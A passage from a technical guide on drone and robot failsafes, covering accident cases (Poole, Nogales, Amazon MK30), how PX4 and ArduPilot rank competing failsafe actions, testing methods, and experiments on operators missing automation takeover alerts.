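The AAIB recommended that DJI document the tilt limit, the battery level that triggers it and the resulting top speed, and tell pilots about them. DJI never replied, according to the AAIB's *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1 Safety Recommendation Document* (2024), and the AAIB closed the recommendation as "Not Adequate". In its *AAIB-27040 accident report extract*, CHIRP asks whether manufacturers disclose enough about their control logic, and in the Poole case DJI clearly had not. A pilot who knows that a drone on one battery can reach only 27 mph can decide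 not to fly it downwind.

Preventing the disconnection would have been better still. The newer Matrice 300 has a safety clip that secures the batteries, and its motors will not start unless the clip is in place. In the Matrice 4 manual, DJI asks the pilot to check that both battery buckles have popped out. The clip is more dependable because it still works when the pilot is in a hurry.

### Load-shedding on a Predator near Nogales

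When a machine loses its main power supply, it can save its battery by switching off less important equipment, which is called load-shedding. The designer has to decide beforehand which equipment the machine can do without, and the choice may depend on what has gone wrong.

Early on 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone was patrolling near the Mexican border in Arizona when its pilot's console froze. He transferred control to a second console, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. A lever that had controlled the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel valve, and its position shut off the fuel. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before transferring control, but he was in a hurry and did not use it.

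After a drone's engine stopped, the aircraft began switching off equipment to conserve its battery. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports that this included the Iridium satellite system, the crew's backup link. The main radio link still worked, but the crew switched it off because they did not know why the aircraft was losing height and wanted to start its lost-link routine. The routine should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 ft and follow a preset course, but it could not climb without engine power. It sank below the radio's line of sight, and the crew could not regain contact. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but no one was injured.

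Load-shedding made recovery harder, though it did not cause the crash. To save power, the aircraft switched off its satellite link, and the automatic ignition system, which was part of the system for restarting the engine, did not work without it. The link could not have replaced the main controls, because it could only have been used to command the autopilot's height, speed and heading.

Keeping the satellite system on would not have been enough. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) points out that the aircraft could not reopen the fuel valve automatically, so somebody still had to send the command. The crew had about two minutes to do this after the engine stopped and before they lost the main link. The NTSB believed the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. A US Coast Guard crew had done so in 2004 after a similar mistake with a closely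 related aircraft.

The aircraft also cut power to its transponder, which reports its identity and height to air traffic control. Controllers then had trouble tracking the unpowered aircraft as it descended out of the airspace reserved for it. Saving the battery for the flight controls made sense, but it increased the risk to other aircraft.

The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to keep the transponder running after an engine failure and to ensure that systems essential to control had power for long enough. It also called for a way to restart the engine without the main radio link, either automatically or by the crew via satellite. A satellite restart would require the satellite system to be one of the last things the aircraft switched off.

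## Ranking failsafes that fire together and testing the result

Engineers usually design a failsafe for one fault at a time. The lost-link routine on the Predator near Nogales was designed for a working engine, so it could not help once the engine had stopped.

A return-to-home failsafe relies on the drone having enough charge for the flight, while an automatic landing relies on the ground below being suitable. If both trigger, the autopilot has to choose one, because the drone cannot both fly home and land where it is.

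Triggers also tend to fire together because one fault can cause another. A drone landing far from its pilot may lose its link as it drops behind trees. A headwind can drain the battery and carry the drone out of radio range, as happened at Poole.

### PX4's order of severity

PX4 ranks its failsafe actions from mildest to most severe:

1. No action
2. Warning
3. Hold position
4. Return
5. Land
6. Disarm, which stops the motors immediately
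7. Flight termination

When several failsafes fire, PX4 takes the most severe of their actions. Suppose a user has set the drone to return if it loses the handheld transmitter and to land if it loses the ground station. If it loses both, it lands, whichever link failed first.

If the chosen action is impossible, PX4 uses the fallbacks described earlier. It lands instead of returning, or simply descends if it cannot land. In the development version, labelled 2.0, a user can replace the descent with flight termination, which is meant for unpiloted aircraft with parachutes.

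A user can also set failsafes to act in stages, so that a mild action can work before a severe one starts. PX4's development version offers this for a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. The user can add an inner boundary where the drone holds position, and reserve flight termination for the outer one. The gap between them has to be at least the drone's braking distance (24 m at 12 m/s in the earlier example) plus a margin. Otherwise, the drone could cross the outer boundary while still braking, and PX4 would terminate the flight.

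PX4 does not check whether the user has set up the boundaries sensibly or whether the stored rally points lie inside the inner one. A drone returning to a rally point between the inner and outer boundaries would trigger the inner boundary's action on the way. A failsafe return should outrank that action if it is a hold, but if it is a landing, the drone should land before reaching the rally point.

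### A landing interrupted by a lost link

Suppose a drone is 1 km from home and 40 m up, with 60 s of power left. It is set to land when its battery reaches the emergency level, and to return home if it loses the ground station for 10 s. It descends at 2 m/s and climbs at 3 m/s, and trees block its link to the ground station when it is below 25 m.

The table compares PX4's rule with a simpler one in which the latest failsafe always takes precedence. With the simpler rule, the pilot selects a landing again each time the drone returns to 40 m.

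| Time | More severe action wins | Latest failsafe wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Landing begins | Landing begins |
| 7.5 s | Link fails at 25 m | Link fails at 25 m |
| 17.5 s | Return triggers at 5 m, but landing outranks it | Return triggers at 5 m and the drone climbs |
| 20 s | Drone touches down | Drone is still climbing |
| 29 s | On the ground | Pilot selects landing again at 40 m |
| 47 s | On the ground | Drone breaks off its second landing at 5 m |
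| 60 s | On the ground | Battery is empty with the drone 37 m up |

The return could not have succeeded, because the flight home would take 100 s at 10 m/s and the drone had only 60 s of power at the start.

An ArduPilot user described much the same sequence in a forum thread, *GCS Failsafe preventing emergency copter landing*. A multicopter with a failing battery is nearly 1 km from home, with about 60 seconds to land among trees and water. Just before touchdown, it loses contact with the ground station and climbs to fly home. The pilot selects Land again and the same thing happens, until the battery runs out and the drone crashes. The post is in the present tense and includes no flight logs, so it may describe a scenario rather than a particular accident. Another participant had noticed the problem about two years earlier and built his own version of the software, which ignored all failsafes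 during a landing.

ArduPilot has since added an option for this, listed in its current multicopter documentation as "Continue if landing on any failsafe". It applies to battery failsafes and to the loss of either link. With it, the drone in the example would land at 20 s, as it does under PX4's rule. The drawback is that the drone keeps descending even if the landing spot is bad. If the pilot was steering it away from a pond when the transmitter failed, it will continue down with nobody steering.

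In the forum account, the pilot had selected Land, so the lost-link failsafe was the only one active. PX4's documented ranking covers only conflicts between failsafes, not what happens when a failsafe triggers a return during a landing the pilot chose. A PX4 user should therefore test both landings selected by the pilot and landings triggered by a failsafe.

Another ArduPilot user reported that a low-battery return had interrupted a landing. His aircraft could both hover and fly on wings, and it was landing at the end of a programmed mission. Hovering takes more current, so the battery voltage dropped below the failsafe limit when the aircraft switched from its wings to its rotors. The aircraft broke off the landing about 4 m above the ground and changed back to winged flight. The user took over and landed it, and wrote that it had been seconds from a power line and a tree.

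This account is also unverified and concerns old software. A reply said the likely cause was that the landing was a step in the mission, so the autopilot was still in mission mode, not Land mode. A rule that protects landings has to cover every kind of landing the aircraft can make.

ArduPilot's multicopter documentation now states that a battery failsafe does nothing if the drone is already returning or landing. That should prevent a similar interruption on a multicopter in Land mode, but aircraft like this one run ArduPilot's fixed-wing software, so their owners need to check that separately. For multicopters, ArduPilot recommends having the first battery layer send the drone home and the second land it. Taken literally, the documentation means that the second layer would do nothing if the drone was already returning. The wording is probably just imprecise, but a user who relies on the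 second layer should test it.

### When the more severe action is worse

PX4's rule gives a bad result when the more severe action is assigned to the less serious fault. Suppose a drone is inspecting a reservoir 400 m from home, 60 m above the water, with 80 per cent charge. As described earlier, it is set to return if it loses the transmitter and to land if it loses the ground station. Interference then cuts both links.

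The ranking selects the landing, and the drone is in the water 30 s later. A return at 10 m/s would have taken about 70 s, including the descent, and used less than 8 per cent of the battery's 900 s endurance. The drone had a good position estimate and plenty of power, so its condition did not require a landing.

No simple rule handles every sequence of faults well:

| Sequence | Latest wins | First wins | More severe wins |
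|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on an empty battery, then link loss calls for return | Climbs away | Lands | Lands |
| Returning after link loss, then empty battery calls for landing | Lands | Flies until power runs out | Lands |
| Returning over water after link loss, then second link loss calls for landing | Lands in water | Returns | Lands in water |

PX4's rule is right in the first two cases, which are probably the most common. The user can correct the third by choosing a return for both link failures and reserving landing for the emergency battery level. PX4 then chooses landing over returning only when the drone is short of power. In general, PX4 users should choose each action with the others in mind, because one severe setting can override all the milder ones.

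The order also doesn't rank actions by how dangerous they are. Flight termination ranks as more severe than disarming, but it is much safer for a drone with a working parachute, because disarming a drone in the air drops it without opening the parachute.

### Looking for a compromise

A ranking always discards one of the competing actions. Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that ranking fails when neither action is good. In their example, one safety feature keeps a drone inside a boundary and another moves it away from a pursuing drone. Near the boundary, the first feature steers it towards the pursuer and the second steers it out of bounds. Flying along the boundary might satisfy both features, but neither generates that action.

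The software generates other possible movements, predicts the result of each and scores it by how much the drone would exceed its requirements. If the drone has to stay at least 2.5 s from the boundary, a path whose closest point is 3.5 s away scores 1.0 and one whose closest point is 2.9 s away scores 0.4. When there are several requirements, the software can use the lowest score, so a path that is dangerous for one requirement scores badly even if it is excellent for another. In simulations of a PX4 drone with four safety features, the drone broke fewer safety requirements and flew more smoothly with this method than with existing ones.

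A return and a landing are harder to blend than two directions of movement. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) tried relaxing the requirements instead. They simulated a drone that carries an organ for transplant and should land if its battery falls below 40 per cent. When this requirement conflicted with the delivery, their software searched for the smallest change that would let the drone satisfy both requirements. It could lower the battery threshold for landing, but never below 20 per cent.

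The researchers ran 25 random scenarios for this drone and 25 for a surveillance drone caught between a boundary and a chaser. They tested two versions of their method and two fixed rankings in each scenario. On average, their method met the combined requirements better than the fixed rankings did. This is partly to be expected, because compromises score well on an average and a fixed ranking gives up one side by design.

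The worst cases matter more for a failsafe, and in those the method could not guarantee that even the relaxed requirements would be met. Sometimes the surveillance drone could no longer avoid the boundary from its position. The worst violation was still about half as large as under the fixed ranking, but Chu and colleagues recommend a ranking when one requirement is critical. On a laptop-class computer, the calculation took an average of 0.28 s of the 0.5 s between control updates, so a small drone's computer might not finish in time.

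Both methods depend on predictions. At Poole, software that used the manual's top speed would have predicted that the drone could make progress into the wind, and might have delayed a landing. The failsafe that lands a drone when its battery is nearly empty is a poor one to compromise on, because descending requires a minimum charge and an error in the prediction leaves no power to correct it.

### Searching for bugs in the autopilot

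Even a good ranking fails if the software implements it incorrectly. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which D. Wang's team sorted 569 autopilot bugs into eight categories, including priority errors. These errors rarely crash the software, so ordinary testing tools can miss them.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)possible*, used language models to search the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots for flaws. One AI agent read the code that handles a command, traced the command's effects through the rest of the autopilot and proposed a flaw. Another wrote a test and ran it in a simulator, and a third read the flight log to see whether the predicted fault had occurred. Two human experts then checked the proposed flaws that remained.

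| Stage | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the first agent proposed | 428 |
| Flaws testable without special hardware | 193 |
| Flaws that the log reader reported | 147 |
| Flaws that the experts confirmed | 107 |
| Total after merging duplicates | 105 |

Most of these flaws had little to do with conflicts between failsafes. In 57 cases, the autopilot mishandled the values in a command, for example by accepting a circular geofence with a negative radius. Only eight were failures to enforce a safeguard. The true number may be higher, because the log reader missed 6 of 25 known faults in a separate trial and could have discarded real ones here too.

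In one of the flaws, a failsafe conflicts with itself. If a PX4 drone strays into a no-fly zone, the geofence failsafe moves it back out. In a narrow corridor between two zones, this can push the drone into the other zone, which triggers a recovery in the opposite direction. The drone can keep going back and forth until the operator takes over or, presumably, the battery failsafe takes effect. Ranking by severity cannot help because both recoveries are equally severe. The software would need to plan a route out of the corridor that avoids both zones.

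An operator can move the home position during a flight, but Liang and colleagues found that PX4 does not consistently check whether the new position lies in a no-fly zone. A later return to home can then take the drone into that zone. If the geofence action is only a hold, PX4 would rank the return above the hold.

They also found that PX4 did not reliably recheck a loaded mission when the operator added a no-fly zone across its path. According to PX4's current documentation, uploading a new geofence plan does trigger a check. Developers may have fixed the flaw since, or the documentation may describe intended rather than actual behavior, so an operator cannot be sure that the drone will avoid a zone added in flight.

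In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how failsafes, pilot commands and flight modes interact. They tested their own group's search-and-rescue system, Drone Response, whose software runs on a separate computer aboard the drone and sends commands to PX4.

Failsafes can also conflict in this arrangement because each layer can have its own. A developer might set the mission software to react after 20 s without a signal and PX4 to react after 60 s. PX4 ranks only its own actions by severity, so the developer has to make sure the mission software stops sending commands when PX4 takes over.

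The researchers used fuzz testing, which means running many automatically varied tests. They varied the stage of flight, the command, the delay before it and disturbances such as noisy satellite positions. The 11,160 simulated tests took 248 hours, and 77 failed. The researchers grouped similar failures into 11 cases. Seven were faults in how the system changed modes, and one was a problem in PX4 itself. The other three were false alarms, because the test software did not recognise one of PX4's names for hovering.

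Over the following 18 months, the system's developers found only one of the eight real faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. The 77 failures cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary flying, because the researchers chose conditions likely to cause trouble.

Such faults are easy to miss because they depend on timing. In one case, the system ignored a pilot who tried to take manual control during take-off. It ignored the command in all 20 runs when it came in the first second, in 65 per cent of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none when it came later. A tester who always waited six seconds would have concluded that manual takeover worked.

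The system also ignored a return command during take-off. The team treated this as a missing requirement, because nobody had specified what a drone should do if told to return when it has barely left the ground. They decided it should land.

Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred as they had in the simulator. In the most dangerous one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and following the onboard computer, which was still sending an old target position. It nearly crashed before the test pilot took over. In the other two faults, the simulated drone ignored a pilot's command after a geofence breach, but the real drone obeyed it. The real geofence was also inconsistent and often triggered earlier than expected. The simulator evidently models geofences poorly, so it could also miss real faults in them.

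### A test sequence

A builder can use much of this without a research team by running free tests first and risking an aircraft only after they pass.

PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* is a web page where the user selects a flight mode, ticks the faults and sees which failsafe action results. It lists about 25 conditions, which make about 300 pairs, or 600 tests if the tester tries both orders. Most users can concentrate on six conditions: both links, battery, position, geofence and wind. These make 15 pairs, or 30 tests in both orders.

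A tester can start with the interrupted landing by setting the battery to its emergency level and then disconnecting the ground station. The output should remain a landing. The tester then clears the battery fault, selects Land as the pilot's intended mode and disconnects the ground station again. This second test covers the case whose outcome the ranking does not determine. The page shows which action PX4 selects, but not whether a drone would have enough power to complete it.

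**Testers should inject faults into a simulated flight.** PX4 has a command for simulating failures such as a stopped motor. The user has to enable it first and should disable it before normal flying. The tester should repeat each fault at several delays, including the first second after a mode change, because of the timing problem in Drone Response.

Pilots can test three failsafes with PX4's written test card, *Test MC_04*. The pilot flies at least 20 m from home, switches off the transmitter and checks that the drone returns. The pilot then disconnects the ground station and checks for a return after 10 s. For the battery, the card sets a warning at 25 per cent, a return at 20 and a landing at 15.

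The card tests each failsafe separately, so a drone could pass and still break off a landing when its link fails. The battery test may also be incomplete, because a drone that starts close to home may land before its charge drops from 20 to 15 per cent. That drop takes 45 s if a full charge lasts 900 s. The pilot could start farther away or set the two levels closer together.

A participant in the ArduPilot thread suggested testing the combination by raising the battery failsafe's voltage limit so that it triggers a landing early, then switching off the transmitter and watching what the drone does. The battery still has plenty of charge, so the pilot can recover if the drone climbs away. The tester has to restart the autopilot between attempts to reset the battery failsafe.

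Combined tests can still destroy an aircraft. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes an Amazon test at Pendleton in which an MK30 avoided another drone and hit a cart. However, the test exposed the conflict away from customers' homes.

Before each flight, the tester should write down what the drone ought to do, then compare the log with that prediction. When Liang and colleagues gave their log reader a specific fault to look for, it found 19 of 25 faults and raised 3 false alarms in 25 normal logs. Without a specific fault to look for, it found 18 faults but raised 11 false alarms.

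The log should include the drone's position and speed as well as its flight mode. In another flaw that Liang and colleagues found, PX4 changed to Hold mode after a pause command, but the drone kept flying towards its next waypoint. A tester who checked only the mode would have missed the flaw.

The builder should repeat the sequence after any change to the settings or software, even one that seems unrelated to failsafes.

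### Two Amazon drones that switched off in the air

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 delivery drones cut power to their own propellers and fell to the ground during test flights at Pendleton. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first was returning from a practice delivery. It had started to land when its motors stopped at 217 ft. Four minutes later, the second drone's motors stopped at 183 ft.

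According to the report, false height readings from the lidar led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors. Investigation records support this. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause of the power loss as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. DroneDJ (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

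Rain's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made rain more likely to confuse their sensors. But according to Flying, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The accounts agree on the software change and the false height, which are enough to explain the shutdown.

Switching off the motors after landing is routine, but in the air it has the same effect as PX4's disarm action. It also overrides every other failsafe, since a drone with its motors off cannot hold its position, return or land. The software should therefore require strong evidence of a landing before it stops the motors.

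Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two switches underneath that closed when the drone touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors agreed, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Two working switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading, but the MK30 did not have them. Amazon called the report misleading and objected to the assumption that the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that its updated software used several inputs so one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March 2025.

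Even without switches, software can check for a landing by reducing thrust slightly before cutting it. A drone on the ground stays where it is, while a drone at 217 ft starts to sink, and the software can then restore thrust.

A simulator could have exposed the fault before either flight. The test would give the new software a height reading of zero while the simulated drone was still 200 ft up, and check that the motors kept running. Amazon does simulate failures, including fog and blocked landing areas, but Flying's account does not list a false height reading among them.

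The crashes happened at a test range, away from the public, but Amazon lost a second drone to the same fault. Amazon probably couldn't have found the cause in four minutes, and the second drone was presumably already in the air and had to land. Flying only one drone at a time on the new software would have limited the loss to one.

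## Making sure the operator notices the takeover

A failsafe can work as designed and still cause trouble if the operator doesn't realise it has started. An operator who thinks the machine is malfunctioning will probably try to correct it, which on many machines cancels the failsafe or works against it.

### Nine operators who fought a robot

In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) staged this situation with a real ground robot. The 13 participants were French defence staff at an aerospace institute who had all operated robots before. The robot was outdoors, and each participant sat in a closed room and saw its surroundings only through its camera. The video filled the top of a 24-inch screen, and other panels showed a map, the mission stage, the control mode and the battery.

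The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side. The participant then took over with a joystick to read both messages, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 m of them. While the participant was busy with this, the experimenter simulated a low battery, and the robot switched to automatic control to return to base. Three things changed on the screen:

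- The battery icon turned orange, with a "Low battery" message below it.
- The mode display flashed the word "Supervised" twice.
- The mission display changed from "Search Target" to "Back to Base".

The participants should have known what to do. The researchers had given them 20 minutes of driving practice, described these alerts and told them to let the robot go home immediately if the battery ran low. Each participant had also rehearsed the situation once.

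Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept driving toward the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the three changes, although they had 50 seconds to notice them. The other four quickly noticed the failure and let the robot return.

Moving the joystick gave the participant control, and releasing it let the robot roll away again. The nine participants were therefore overriding a failsafe without knowing it had started. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe this back-and-forth as a competition in which either side can take control from the other indefinitely.

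An eye tracker and a heart monitor recorded the participants throughout. The table gives the results for the period after the low-battery event.

| | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot return |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery display | None | All four |
| Viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats/min | 3.2 beats/min |

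The first row is the most informative because it supports the nine participants' claim that they had missed the battery warning, rather than seen it and carried on. The heart rates are harder to interpret. The four who released the joystick were no longer driving, so they had less to do and more time to look around. Their calm may have been a result of giving up the target, not the reason they noticed the alert. They had also looked at more of the screen before the battery event, so some people may be less prone to fixation, but four people are too few to establish that.

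With only 13 participants, the true share of operators who would miss these alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 87 per cent. The experiment also used only one type of conflict and had no comparison group doing the same task without a conflict, so it is difficult to tell what caused the fixation. Dehais and colleagues argue that the conflict caused stress and narrowed the participants' attention. However, the participants' gaze had been narrowing onto the video since the start of the mission, and they needed the video to read the target. They may have missed the alerts because they were already absorbed in the video, and the conflict may have followed from that. In either case, most participants missed three accurate alerts on the screen, even though they had just learned what the alerts meant.

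### Taking the picture away

An extra alarm may not help an operator who isn't looking at the alarms, so Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried removing what the operator was looking at. This follow-up used the same robot and task, although it was published before the paper on the 13 participants.

The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to two groups. The 12 in the control group got the three alerts as before. For the other 11, the video also disappeared for one second when the battery event began. An explanation then replaced it for three seconds and stayed on top of the returning video for three more. Tessier and Dehais give its wording as "Battery failure, robot returning to base". The robot stood still throughout.

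In the control group, eight of the 12 persisted and said they had noticed none of the alerts. In the other group, all 11 noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing, and ten let it return. The eleventh deliberately carried on, believing enough power remained. If the blank screen and message had no effect, random assignment would produce a difference this large only about one time in 100. Tessier and Dehais report that nine people complied, not ten, apparently in the same experiment, but this would not change the conclusion.

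The group that lost the picture afterwards spent 60 per cent of its viewing time on the video, compared with 91 per cent for the control group. Its average heart rate was 1.6 beats per minute above resting, compared with 11.5 for the control group.

The experiment combined removing the picture, showing the operator an explanation and stopping the robot. The eye-tracking data help to separate the effects of these changes. Nine of the 11 operators looked away from the video area during the blank second, before the explanation appeared, and five of them looked straight at the battery gauge. Blanking the screen therefore seems to be enough to make people look elsewhere, but they might not have understood the situation without the message. A third group that saw the message over live video would have shown whether the blanking was necessary.

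Hiding the video is dangerous while the machine is moving. A drone flying at 12 m/s would travel 48 m during the four seconds without video. A multicopter could hover first, but a fixed-wing aircraft could not. Dehais and colleagues recommend removing information only in highly hazardous situations, after ordinary alerts have failed. They did not test that sequence, because their screen went blank at the same moment as the ordinary alerts.

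### What later studies add

The researchers planned to repeat the first experiment with smaller indoor robots, more participants and more kinds of conflict. A published repetition of either experiment with new participants is hard to find. The follow-up's control group does not clearly count as one, because it may consist largely of people from the first experiment. Neither paper reports this, but the average age and the average number of screen areas viewed would both fit if the 13 people in the control group were the 12 from the first experiment plus one 23-year-old. The education figures fit less well.

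Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) reanalysed eye movements from the 23 participants in the follow-up in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, so their paper doesn't repeat the experiment either. They looked for signs of fixation that software could detect without knowing the screen's layout, and found that the control group's eyes moved more slowly after the battery event. A system that could detect fixation reliably might blank the screen only for operators who needed it. *A Neuroergonomics Approach*, a review of such work, describes a search-and-rescue system that estimated the operator's attention and shifted control between person and robots accordingly.

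The closest later test, *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020), used a milder interruption. Twenty-two experienced air traffic controllers managed simulated traffic in two 15-minute sessions, each with six collision alerts that appeared as flashing text beside an aircraft. In one session, an orange-red tint also covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds but left everything readable.

The controllers detected 69 per cent of the alerts with the tint and 58 per cent without it, a gain of less than one alert per session. Their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds, and their handling of the other traffic did not get measurably worse. The researchers had deliberately not explained the tint, and half the controllers misunderstood it. Some thought that the screen or software had failed, or that the researchers were trying to distract them. With the tint, those who understood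 it detected 92 per cent of the alerts, and the others detected 47 per cent. Understanding probably helped, but the researchers grouped the controllers afterwards, and those who worked out its purpose may simply have been more observant.

Stronger interruptions can interfere with the operator's main task. In another air traffic control experiment, *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, two intrusive designs made controllers perform worse at that task, while a simpler animated box caught their attention without doing so. A designer should therefore measure both how quickly the operator responds and how well they keep flying.

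*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, covers takeovers in the opposite direction, where the human takes control from the machine. Its 33 participants watched simulated video of a ground vehicle that stopped and asked whether they wanted to take over or let it continue. The vehicle waited for an answer, so the thesis shows how people handle a request they have noticed but doesn't test whether they miss a takeover.

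A drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle, and its view sometimes showed an obstacle that was gone when the vehicle arrived. Participants chose to take over in 32 per cent of those cases, compared with 8 per cent when the two views agreed. Several were confused about when the drone had taken its picture. Two thought the drone was following the vehicle, although the researchers had told them it flew ahead. An alert that shows an old picture or reading should therefore also show when it was taken.

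Participants also rated the system less reliable when it asked for their decision (4.7 on a seven-point scale) than when it handled the same scenes alone (5.1). Andersson and Othman note that when both views were clear, nothing explained why the vehicle had stopped. They suggest other reasons for the lower rating, such as the video ending before participants saw the result of their decision.

### The messages at Poole

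The robot operators were looking at the wrong part of the screen. The police pilot at Poole, whose drone drifted away on one battery, had good reason not to look at the screen at all, because the rules required him to keep the drone in sight. The AAIB worked out from the flight data which messages his controller had displayed.

| Time after take-off | Event | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0:24 | One battery disconnects | Battery communication is abnormal; land as soon as possible and check the battery |
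| 0:48 | Wind reaches 10 m/s | "High Wind Velocity. Fly with caution." |
| 1:11 | Wind reaches 12 m/s, the drone's limit | "High Wind Velocity. Fly with caution." |

None of these messages came with a sound. The pilot said that messages appeared for a few seconds and then moved to a list, where they also soon disappeared. DJI could not tell investigators how long messages stayed visible.

The pilot remembered a battery communication error but not the instruction to land. The AAIB listed this among the main causes of the accident and thought the instruction may have disappeared too soon. It was probably the most useful of the three messages. The drone was still only 181 m away when the first wind message appeared 24 seconds later.

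The wind messages also misled him. He expected an instruction to land if the wind became too strong, so he took "fly with caution" to mean that he could continue, which the AAIB considered reasonable. DJI's software distinguished between two levels of wind warning but showed the pilot the same words for both, and the manual did not explain the messages. The drone calculated the wind speed but did not display it. The second warning came nearly six minutes before the drone began its unsuccessful return.

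The AAIB recommended that DJI's apps alert the pilot when the wind exceeds the limit and tell them to land as soon as possible. It also recommended that every flight safety message come with a sound. DJI replied that the drone was long out of production, the apps were very outdated and the changes would be technically very challenging. The AAIB rated both replies "Not Adequate" and closed the recommendations with no action planned. It accepted that the work might be difficult, but pointed out that one of the apps was still available and remained the only practical way to warn pilots flying this model.

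The police force has since switched to the Matrice 300, which displays the wind speed and marks unread messages with a red number on a bell icon. A pilot who misses a message can read it later, but only by looking down at the controller.

An audible alert would have given the Poole pilot a reason to look down, but he might still not have understood what he saw. The Reaper crew at Kanoya had a loud beep and still misread the go-around, much as the Global Hawk crew misjudged what their aircraft would do next.

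### A checklist for a takeover alert

An alert should tell the operator what the machine is doing, why, how soon it will act and what the operator can still change. The evidence is stronger for some of these items than for others.

| Item | Example for a low-battery return | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine is doing | "Returning home: climbing to 60 m first" | Experimental evidence, but mixed with the effects of the blank screen and the stop |
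| Why | "Battery low" | The same evidence |
| How long until it acts | "Starts in 10 s" | Judgement |
| What the operator can still change | "Change flight mode to cancel" | Judgement, informed by accidents |

The message in the follow-up experiment covered the first two items in six words. Naming the action may not be enough if the machine starts with an unexpected movement. At Lode, the pilot cut the motors when his drone climbed before an automatic landing. A message that said only "Landing" would have been accurate but would not have prepared him for the climb.

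None of the experiments tested a countdown. The Chalmers participants took an average of 3.6 seconds to decide, with the vehicle stopped and no driving to do, and most had seen a picture of the scene a few seconds before the request. A pilot who is steering will probably need longer, so a three-second countdown seems too short unless the danger is immediate. If the machine has to act at once, the alert should say that the takeover has already started.

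The last item matters because operators can cancel a failsafe by accident. The Poole pilot cancelled his return by selecting Sport mode, and the robot operators overrode theirs whenever they moved the joystick. The alert should name the control that cancels the action and update when the pilot's or operator's options change. For example, if a return becomes a landing that the pilot can steer but not cancel, continuing to show the old cancel instruction is worse than showing no instruction.

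How the alert reaches the operator also matters:

- Put it where the operator is already looking. The robot experiments support this, though they did not test a message over live video by itself.
- Add a sound if the operator may be watching the machine instead of the screen. This rests on the AAIB's analysis of one accident. Using the same sound for minor notices would probably teach pilots to ignore it.
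- Keep the message visible until the operator acknowledges it or the condition ends, and use different words when the operator should do something different. Both follow from Poole, but no experiment cited here compared the alternatives.
- Put the instruction first. This is a judgement based on the Poole battery message, in which the instruction to land came after a description of the fault.
- Teach operators what the alert means. The air traffic experiment supports this, but the robot operators missed their alerts despite training.

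A designer can test the alert by giving operators a demanding task and triggering the failsafe without telling them when to expect it. Afterwards, the operators should be able to explain what the machine did, why it did it and how they could have changed its response. A few successful trials are weak evidence that the alert works. If a third of all operators would miss it, five testers have a 13 per cent chance of all noticing it. With ten testers, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

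## Letting a pilot cancel or overrule a drone's failsafe

DJI, PX4 and ArduPilot all let the pilot cancel a low-battery return, but they differ in how the pilot cancels it and what the drone does next.

### Cancelling a low-battery failsafe

The table applies when the PX4 user has chosen the recommended battery setting and the ArduPilot user has set a return followed by a landing.

| Stage | DJI Matrice 4 | PX4 | ArduPilot multicopter |
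|---|---|---|---|
| Before the return | Pilot can cancel during a countdown | Drone holds position; changing mode takes over, moving the sticks does not | No pause, but the voltage must stay low for ten seconds |
| During the return | Return button, pause button or a full pull back on the stick ends it | Changing mode usually ends it | Changing mode ends it |
| During the low-battery landing | Pilot can steer and change the descent rate, but not cancel | Changing mode usually ends it | Changing mode ends it |
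| After a cancelled return | Drone lands when its charge is only enough to descend | Drone lands at the emergency level | Drone lands at the second layer, if the user has set one |

DJI does not explain why the pilot can cancel the return but not the landing. The likely reason is the difference in remaining charge. While the drone has enough charge to get home, the pilot may have a good reason to use some of the reserve. Once it has only enough to descend, it will run out of power and fall if it keeps flying.

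The pilot can still push the throttle up during the landing, perhaps to clear a roof, but this uses charge that the descent needs. Suppose the landing begins at 50 m with exactly enough charge for a 25 s descent at 2 m/s. If the pilot holds the drone's altitude for 10 s, the drone runs out of charge 20 m above the ground.

A drone that doesn't let its pilot cancel a low-battery failsafe protects the people below if the battery reading is right. But the failsafe puts them at risk if the reading is wrong, as it may have been at Garstang, and a pilot who suspects the error can only steer the drone, not stop the failsafe.

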